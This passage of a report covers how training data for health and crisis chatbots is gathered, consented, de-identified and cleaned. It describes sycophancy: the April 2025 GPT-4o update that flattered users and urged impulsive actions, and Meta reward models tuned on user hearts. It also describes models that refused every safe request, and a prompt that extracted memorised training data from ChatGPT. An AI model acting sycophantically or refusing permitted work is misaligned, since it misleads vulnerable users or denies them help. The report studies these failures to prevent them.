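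| Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 models | HealthBench | Physicians improved the models' answers by editing them; unaided physicians scored lowest |
| GPT-4.1 and o3, April 2025 | HealthBench | The models outscored physicians without any editing |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | HealthBench Professional, built from physician-written conversations | GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians; physicians scored 43.7 |
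| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Ratings by a separate panel of physicians, covering 3,500 replies | The model's replies rated higher than physicians' on every criterion |

The models improved quickly over this period. On HealthBench as a whole, GPT-4o scored 0.32 in August 2024 and o3 scored 0.60 the following year.

OpenAI designed all of these tests, but the results are hard to dismiss. In the two 2026 comparisons, the physicians had unlimited time and access to the internet, though not to AI. About a third of HealthBench Professional comes from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have favoured the human writers. Long replies can earn rubric points by including more information, but the benchmark's scoring adjusts for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Outside OpenAI, blinded physicians in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) also rated their peers' replies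 to patients below those of every AI system tested. The gap in accuracy was small, with the main AI system averaging 2.45 and the physicians 2.28.

OpenAI acknowledges that physicians do not normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. This is a problem for comparing their clinical skill with a model's, but it matters less to a developer who commissions demonstrations, because those replies are what the developer is paying for. A stronger objection is that these tests cover health questions in general, and explaining a lab result well is very different from replying well to someone who is suicidal or delusional.

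Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues' study of the eye surgeons suggests that physicians write shorter and worse answers from scratch than when they edit a model's draft. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: on a blank page, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by giving GPT-4o instructions for changing its draft. Other surgeons in the study rated the answers without knowing how they had been written. Answers from scratch averaged 90 characters, against 335 for edited drafts, and scored worse for accuracy, completeness and safety. When asked about taking blood-pressure medicine on the day of surgery, one surgeon replied only that the patient should follow their doctor's instructions. Training a current model to imitate many answers like that would probably make it worse.

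The surgeons' edits were often valuable, though. One surgeon corrected GPT-4o's claim that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. GPT-4o also advised six hours of fasting, which suits general anaesthesia, but most cataract patients have a local anaesthetic and need only two. Surgeons replaced the name of one operation with the name of the type more common in India, and they deleted far more than they added because they thought patients wanted short, definite answers. Editing lets experts correct a model's specific faults without having to write everything else themselves.

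Experts who edit a draft may stop disagreeing with it. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One surgeon left in advice to wash the head after a week, although he would have told patients to wait two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Teams will still want to use drafts because AI recommendations can improve experts' work. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians' plans followed guidelines in 50.5% of cases before they saw an AI recommendation and in 70.0% afterwards. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both the benefit and the danger, from an experiment in which physicians committed to an answer before they saw the model's, then decided whether to change it. Similarly, before showing experts a draft, a team could have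 each of them note the two or three things a reply must contain. It could also plant errors in some drafts to see who catches them.

Demonstrations are still useful for behaviour the model almost never produces. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model generates. If the model asks directly about suicide in one of every 1,000 replies, and training samples 16 replies to each prompt, only about 1.6% of prompts will produce an example to reward. A modest number of demonstrations can make the behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. They can also introduce a new policy or a local service that the model has no reason to mention on its own.

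For behaviour the model already sometimes produces, experts may contribute more by defining a good reply. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies for OpenAI, which turns their feedback into rubrics. Mu and colleagues tested a version of this idea by breaking their policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains judgemental language, and using a language model's grades as part of the reward. Researchers labelled only 518 replies to tune the grader. In human evaluations, the resulting model refused 3% of safe requests, compared with 15% for a model trained on annotators' demonstrations and rankings, but it gave unsafe replies 2.7% of the time, while the other model gave none. Those unsafe replies would be a serious problem in sensitive domains. A statement such as "the reply is warm without being intrusive" would also be much harder to grade than a refusal.

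### Facts that the model does not know

A clinician's demonstration may include facts the model never learned, such as the opening hours of a local clinic or a guideline that changed last month. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to state things it has no basis for, and the model may do the same when answering other questions.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each of a large set of short factual questions 170 times, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the unknown facts it learned. With half the examples unknown,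 accuracy was 43.0% when training stopped at its best point and 38.8% when it continued until the model had learned everything. With only unknown examples, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model that always answered. For questions about drug doses, avoiding that many wrong answers would be well worth losing some correct ones.

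The experiment used one model and answers of a few words, so the size of the effect in long medical conversations is uncertain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) supports the general worry, citing research in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the replies to unfamiliar examples in their training data. A model that has learned to recite clinic phone numbers it did not know might therefore invent a plausible number for a clinic in another city.

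A related problem arises when experts edit a model's drafts using information that the model did not have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical visits for which an AI scribe had drafted notes from the conversation. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support, such as an added lab result. No public collection of such edits exists, so the researchers simulated edits to hospital summaries, based on summaries that clinicians had written, and fine-tuned three small models on the simulated edits. The models' summaries became more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patient's notes. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

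When Jeong and colleagues reversed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. They judged the original model more faithful than the one trained on raw edits in eight cases. They judged the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the original in nine. The sample is tiny and the edits are partly artificial, but the remedy also suits commissioned dialogues. A reviewer should check that every specific fact in a reply appears in the prompt or is one the model can already produce correctly. If a local phone number matters, the team can put a directory of services in the prompt and have the clinician write a reply that uses it.

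### Testing for gaps before buying more

A set of dialogues can train a model badly even if each dialogue is excellent. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on annotators' data refused every safe request in their test set. The annotators had rated several replies to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal marked as bad. The data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model learned that refusing was nearly always acceptable. This safety data made up 1% of the examples used to train the reward model. The team fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker replies to each safe prompt with a refusal.

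They discovered the fault only after a full run of reinforcement learning. A developer can find such faults more cheaply by commissioning a small first batch, perhaps one dialogue for each important cell of the grid, training a model on it, and having clinicians talk to the model. The clinicians should try pairs of messages that look alike but need different replies, such as a novelist's question about an overdose and the same question from someone who has just lost their job. If the model treats both as emergencies, the next batch should include more dialogues with novelists.

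The instructions will need revision too. Mu and colleagues describe auditing annotators' work every week to find gaps in the guidance. For instance, they had asked for "diverse" replies and had to explain what they meant with concrete examples.

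## Obtaining consent and protecting privacy in real conversations

Clinicians who write dialogues for a developer know that their work will be used for training, but someone who tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their lithium may not realize that their messages could be used this way too. Before a team uses a log, it needs to know who agreed to its use, what they agreed to, whether they can withdraw their consent, and what will happen to details about other people they mentioned.

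### Forms of consent

Researchers ask for the fullest consent. They explain the study, its risks and who will see the data. An ethics board reviews the plan, and participants can leave the study. Participants in the Therabot trial consented this way. The process is slow, and people may write differently when they know that researchers will read their messages.

In an opt-in donation, users choose to share their chats. Sehgal and colleagues collected ChatGPT histories from 766 people this way. The donors had written most of these chats with no study in mind, although donors can delete embarrassing chats before sharing the rest. WildChat's creators instead gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their chats collected. These users knew about the collection from the start, which may partly explain why WildChat contains so much casual and creative use.

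Most chatbot companies train on users' chats unless the user changes a setting. This produces far more data but gives the weakest evidence of agreement, since many users never see the setting. A developer can also license a de-identified archive, in which the owner has removed or altered details so that nobody can readily link a record to a person. AMIE's developers, for example, licensed transcripts of medical consultations.

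| Form | What the person agreed to | Whether they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Research consent | A particular study, after hearing its risks | Usually, until researchers analyse or publish the data |
| Opt-in donation | Handing over chats for a stated use | From future use, but not from copies already published |
| Default-on terms | Terms that they may not have read | From future training |
| Licensed archive | Often only treatment, a recording or an earlier study | Rarely, because nobody can tell which record is theirs |

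A user's consent does not cover other people mentioned in the conversation. If a woman asks whether her brother's new pills could be making him paranoid, she discloses information about his health that he has not agreed to share. The team can change his name, town and job while keeping the drug and the symptoms, which a good reply depends on. If the remaining details would still identify him, the team should leave the conversation out of the training data.

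Withdrawing consent also has limits, because deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it. A team can at least record which conversation each training example came from and which terms applied, so that it can leave withdrawn conversations out of the next training run.

### The law in Europe and the United States

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. For a chatbot company, the most relevant exception is explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. The regulation defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and under its recitals, silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. People can withdraw consent at any time, though this does not make earlier processing unlawful. A separate exception covers scientific research,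 but only where EU or national law provides for it.

Companies often rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis in Article 6 that does not require consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that this basis can support AI training in some circumstances. However, Article 9 does not list legitimate interests among its exceptions, so a default-on setting is a weak basis for training on a European user's account of their psychosis. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a further exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite efforts to keep it out. This would help a developer who had missed some mentions of illness much more than one who had selected conversations because they mentioned it.

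The main American health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, claims clearing houses, most healthcare providers, and the "business associates" who handle patient data for them. It would usually cover a chatbot that a hospital provides to its patients, but it generally does not cover someone's personal ChatGPT account, even if they paste in a letter from the hospital. In that case, OpenAI is not handling the letter on the hospital's behalf.

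HIPAA still matters to developers who buy archives, because it offers two ways to de-identify a medical record:

- Under "safe harbor", the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, IP addresses, most places smaller than a state and all dates more specific than a year. It must do the same for the patient's relatives, employers and household members, and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains.
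- Under "expert determination", someone with suitable statistical expertise concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons.

After either procedure, HIPAA no longer restricts the record, and its owner can license it for training without asking the patient.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap by pursuing companies that break their privacy promises. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had promised to keep users' health information private but shared email addresses and intake questionnaire answers with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. In 2023, the FTC required it to pay $7.8 million and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. In a similar case in 2024, the telehealth company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million after sending data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn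 and TikTok. Neither case involved training a model, but a developer who promised confidentiality and then trained on the chats would face the same kind of complaint. FTC staff also warned in February 2024 that a company could break the law by quietly changing its terms to allow AI training on data it already held.

The FTC can make a company destroy a model as well as the data used to train it. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes the FTC's 2022 order requiring WW International and Kurbo to destroy any models built with information that Kurbo collected from children under 13. Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had to destroy models built with its users' biometric data. A team that trains on chats without valid consent therefore risks losing the model as well as the chats.

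Recent US state laws mostly require companies to disclose information about their training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. xAI asked a court to block the law, and the state opposed the request, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*. A Connecticut law passed in 2025 requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, goes further for mental-health chatbots by generally prohibiting suppliers from selling or sharing users' messages and identifiable health information, but it does not prevent a supplier from training its own model on them.

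### What the large developers do by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats too. The comparison relies on what the companies published, which King and colleagues found often left out essential information.

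Until August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' chats. It then asked each user to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already set to allow it. It also extended storage to five years for users who allowed training, compared with 30 days for those who did not. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Both companies exclude business customers' data from training by default.

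Since that comparison, some developers have started to treat health products separately. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. Anthropic made a similar promise that month about medical records that users connect to Claude. Both promises apply only to these features, so someone who asks about chest pain in an ordinary chat gets no extra protection. They could also make the remaining logs less useful for medical training, because people with long illnesses and many lab results have the most reason to move to a health product, and if they do, their conversations won't be in the training data.

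### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers exchange text messages with people in crisis. In 2018 it launched Loris, a company that sold software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations, and it shared de-identified crisis conversations with the company. The charity owned part of Loris, and for a time Nancy Lublin ran both. Levine (2022) revealed the details in the Politico article *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions*.

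The charity argued that it had removed identifying details, that texters had agreed to its terms, and that Loris could help pay for a free service. It also thought that lessons from crisis conversations could make other conversations more empathetic. Critics, including former volunteer Tim Reierson, objected that people who text a crisis line do not expect a company to use their words to improve customer service. They also doubted that a suicidal person can meaningfully consent through a link to a long legal document. But the charity had a practical reason not to ask more questions at that moment, because a consent form could drive away someone who needs help.

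Three days after the article appeared, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. People objected to the purpose, whether or not any texter could be identified, so better de-identification would not have answered them. A developer who wanted to train a crisis chatbot on the same conversations would have a more sympathetic purpose than Loris, but the same weak consent. The developer could ask texters for consent a week after the conversation, when many of them would be calmer, and exclude anyone who didn't reply.

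### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including some that posed as therapists and physicians. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the service had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

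The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, made the filing because it wanted a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Rijo (2026), in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*, describes the ombudsman as an independent person who tells the court whether a sale would break the company's privacy promises. US bankruptcy law restricts a sale of personal information if the privacy policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing prohibited the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). Character Technologies argued that it did not need an ombudsman because its policy allowed the transfer.

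The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer. The Trustee also quoted the chatbot, which told users who asked that it was a "safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, and the Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November.

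By then Character Technologies had chosen an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. Its backers had formed it in Delaware the day before it was chosen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the bidder. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract called for a court order allowing the transfer of the chats "without requiring any further consent". Character Technologies made assurances in the contract about users' consent and age checks, but these expire when the sale closes.

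The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's plan to auction users' chats. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. It included users' IP addresses and the risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. Some of these users had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The attorneys general cited a line in the privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and argued that state law prohibited the sale. They added, in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could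 resell the chats. However, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that the old policy would bind the buyer, though the buyer could offer users incentives to accept a new one.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the buyer will keep running the service and needs the chats so users can still open them. It also promises not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale needs the court's approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

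The company's argument is partly reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. But the buyer can show people their old chats without having the right to train new models on them, so the court could allow access and require fresh consent for training. The exclusion of minors is also narrower than the states wanted, because they asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors. A 19-year-old's account could contain everything they wrote at 15, and some children will have given a false age.

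Jones notes that Character.AI already trains on users' interactions and that the sale includes its models. Deleting a child's chats would therefore not remove what the models learned from them, which makes the dispute harder to resolve. The company has pointed out that users in the United Kingdom and the EU can opt out of training, but Americans don't have the same choice. In a separate lawsuit, Kentucky's attorney general accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model, according to FKKS's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*.

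Other developers may want to buy data from failed companies. Smalley reports that Google offered the bankrupt airline Spirit $10 million for employees' personal data to use in training. In *The New Distressed Asset*, the law firm Spencer Fane considers it almost certain that companies did not tell users their data might train a competitor's language model. It also warns that a bankruptcy sale may not override the GDPR or California's privacy law. A developer that wants people to trust it with conversations about suicide could promise to delete them or ask for consent again before any change of owner.

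### Why removing names is not enough

A life story can identify someone without containing a name. Suppose a chat log shows that its author lives in a state with 6 million adults, is a nurse, has twins, and lost a brother to drowning. If 1% of adults there are nurses, 2% of those have twins, and one in 1,000 of those lost a brother that way, only about one person fits:

6,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 1.2

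None of these details is a name, date or address, so software that removes such identifiers would leave them all in. Human reviewers are more likely to notice the detail about the brother, but removing it could make the user's grief incomprehensible. Reviewers can instead change such a detail, for example from a drowning to a car accident, as long as the reply still makes sense.

Language models have made it much easier to identify people from anonymous text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used them to match anonymous writing to real people, including some participants in interviews that Anthropic had published without names. In their best results, the method identified 68% of people when tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, while the best older method identified almost nobody. People who talk to a chatbot for months reveal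 far more than they would in one interview.

Training on the logs creates a second risk, because models can memorise text and later reproduce it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text from GPT-2, checked 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were. Some of these contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced text from its training data instead. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

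Both experiments recovered mainly web text from the models' initial training. Fine-tuning on chats with the user's turns masked should be somewhat safer, since the model is not trained to predict the user's words. But it is still trained to predict the assistant's replies, which often repeat what the user said ("I'm so sorry about your brother Daniel"). A developer who reverses the mask to build a simulated user loses this protection. Duplicates also increase memorisation, so a team should look for repeated text, such as an account of an assault that one user pasted into 20 chats.

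### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

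The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting people more. The second number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that training without Anna's chats would produce a model that reveals her diagnosis, perhaps by coincidence. If we ignore δ, including her chats at ε = 1 could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000. At ε = 8, the limit is about 30%, since e⁸ is about 2,981. The real risk may be much lower than this limit, but the guarantee alone would not reassure Anna very much.

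Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's influence at every training step and adding random noise to the combined update. They need to decide whether an "example" is a conversation or a person. If the guarantee is ε = 1 for each conversation, someone who contributed 20 conversations has a weaker guarantee, ε = 20.

The noise makes the model worse, and how much worse depends on the task. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 87.8% at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without differential privacy. Training a whole model privately lowers performance much more. Google trained VaultGemma this way in 2025, with ε of at most 2, and judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

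Differentially private training probably reduces accuracy most for rare emergencies. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that it reduced accuracy more for groups with few examples. This is nearly unavoidable, because training that hides whether any one person took part cannot learn much from a situation that only one or two people described. Developers can also use differential privacy to generate artificial prompts that resemble real ones, and then have experts answer them.

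### How opt-outs change the data

Even perfect privacy protection would not make a consented dataset representative, because the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Suppose a service has a million users, and 0.15% of them have crisis conversations, which is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If 60% of those users opt out of training, compared with 30% of everyone else, the remaining pool looks like this:

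| | Users with crisis conversations | Other users | Crisis share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opt-outs | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| After opt-outs | 600 | 698,950 | 0.086% |

The team loses 60% of its crisis users, and their share of the pool falls by about 43%. These opt-out rates are invented, and the bias could go the other way because people in crisis may be less likely to look through a settings menu. If only 20% of them opted out, their share would rise to 0.17%. In *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009) reviewed studies that asked patients for permission to use their records. Patients who agreed often differed from those who refused, but not in a consistent direction.

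A team therefore has to measure the bias in its own product. If its terms and the law allow it to run a safety classifier on every conversation, it can count crises among users who opted out, without training on their conversations. In the example above, it could then restore the original share of crisis users by giving each remaining one 1.75 times the weight of other users (0.70 / 0.40). Doing this by repeating their conversations also makes the model more likely to memorise them.

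Weighting cannot replace conversations that are missing altogether. A parent who fears losing custody has a strong reason to opt out before telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. If nearly all such parents opt out, the 600 remaining users will include almost none of them, and clinicians will have to write the missing conversations.

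## Turning conversation logs into training examples

A log records what a chatbot said, which may be far from what it should have said. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate the logged replies in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat. Its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges its replies against another model's, and from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Some of the logged replies came from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A developer therefore has to decide which conversations to keep, what to do with the logged replies, and whose judgement of them to trust.

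### Selecting and cleaning conversations

WildFeedback keeps about 3% of the conversations in WildChat, those in which users complained, corrected the chatbot or asked for a revision. This suits a general assistant, but someone who reads a poor reply about suicide may close the window without responding. For sensitive domains, a team should select conversations by the user's situation, even though its classifier will wrongly flag many.

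The next step is to remove duplicates. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 5% of user messages in WildChat repeat an earlier request without adding anything. Software can easily remove exact copies. It usually finds near-copies by converting each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then removes messages whose lists are very similar. The team should set a high similarity threshold, because "I want to stop taking my lithium" and "I've stopped taking my lithium" look almost identical but need different replies. It should also limit how many conversations come from one person. *WildReward* found that, among training sets of equal size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models.

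A model can often learn the most from conversations that contain unsafe replies. Deleting these conversations is simplest, but the team can instead keep the user's message and either discard the reply or use it as the rejected response in a preference pair.

The team must also check who wrote each part of a message. A log labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, but users paste in discharge letters, texts from a partner and replies from other chatbots. If software splits such a message wrongly, the model could learn to imitate the partner. Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, write new assistant replies to fit the surrounding conversation. This removed the old models' replies, but a small model's answers about lithium could easily be wrong too.

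### Labelling and rewriting replies

Users' reactions are a cheap source of labels, but estimates of how often users react differ. *WildReward* classified 17% of follow-up messages in a WildChat sample as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. Jin and colleagues reported that users retried a request with some feedback in about 36% of WildChat follow-ups. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Jin and colleagues count added clarifications as feedback.

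Language models also make many mistakes when they label reactions. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations and marked every message that contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of these messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

User reactions can be misleading training data even when they are labelled correctly. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, and Liu and colleagues found that they tend to praise it when it complies with an improper one. *WildReward* used a language model to find complaints about proper refusals and corrected about 572 labels, equivalent to 0.3% of its final 186,000 examples. The smaller of its two reward models then preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful reply,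 fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. In a health service, a chatbot trained with this reward model might refuse to answer ordinary questions about doses.

*WildReward* also treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign that the user liked the reply. This is reasonable when someone asks for more detail about a recipe, but dangerous when someone asks a chatbot for more evidence that the neighbours are spying on them.

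Developers can also use a user's complaint to rewrite the reply that prompted it. Jin and colleagues had a model revise each unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message, then trained on both versions, with the revision marked as better. They discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, which removed some harmful suggestions from users. In a separate test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out which step looked wrong without giving the answer. Training on the resulting revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

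Liu and colleagues had less success when they used a stronger model to replace replies that users had disliked. They gave the model either the original question and the user's complaint or the question alone. On one of their two datasets, a reward model given only the question scored the complaint-based reply higher in 19% of comparisons. When the reward model was also given the complaint, this rose to only 48%. Training on complaint-based replies helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. A complaint often adds a new request ("make it shorter"), and a reply that meets one person's request may be worse for everyone else who asks the same question.

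### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method does without both labels and rewrites. It divides each conversation into tuples (x, y, o), where x is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, y is the chatbot's reply, and o is the user's next message. The model being trained calculates the probability of each token in the reply twice, first from x alone and then from x and o together. The second calculation uses hindsight, because the model can see how the user reacted. The training signal for the i-th token is

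Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

Aᵢ is positive when hindsight makes a token more probable, so training reinforces that token, and negative when hindsight makes it less probable, so training discourages it. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model's predictions with hindsight are used to train the same model to respond without it.

Suppose a user writes "I don't want to be here any more", the chatbot suggests calling 988, and the user replies "I meant this job". If the probability of "988" is 0.30 without hindsight and 0.02 when the model is also given the user's follow-up, the signal is log(0.02 / 0.30) = −2.71, and training makes the model less likely to mention 988. If the user had instead asked for a pasta recipe, the two probabilities would be similar, so training would hardly change the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw this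 pattern in follow-ups unrelated to the chatbot's reply.

This example also shows a weakness of hindsight in sensitive domains. The chatbot couldn't have known that the user meant a job, and the next person to send the same message may be suicidal. A clinician would probably want the model to learn to ask what the user means.

The researchers used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which yielded about 50,000 tuples. As a check, they also trained on an equally large random sample of WildChat. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

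| Benchmark | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general replies) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, but the method needed no annotators, and the losses on uncurated data were small. Results varied between models. Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding.

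None of the benchmarks includes conversations about illness or distress, and there are reasons to expect worse results on them. For long conversations, the researchers kept only the last five messages of the history, so the model would not see a mention of lithium ten messages earlier. The method also relies on the model interpreting the user's reaction sensibly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Base models mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did. If a user insists that their psychiatrist is wrong about lithium, the model with hindsight may back down, and self-distillation would then train the model to give the wrong advice from the start. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell benign feedback from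 adversarial feedback, and suggest that adding principles to the hindsight prompt might help.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o failure

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are easier to interpret than follow-up messages, but training on them rewards whatever users like at the time. This can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correction.

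OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

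Before launch, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and trusted the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April it had realised its mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such problems even when user tests look good.

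OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. A live experiment at Meta provides better evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies Meta AI chatbot users would react to with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

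The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Both scored lower on separate measures of helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Their tone also became more bubbly, and with too much training on hearts, the model began to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also penalised some proper refusals, since users rarely give those a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped.

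### Learning to manipulate a vulnerable minority

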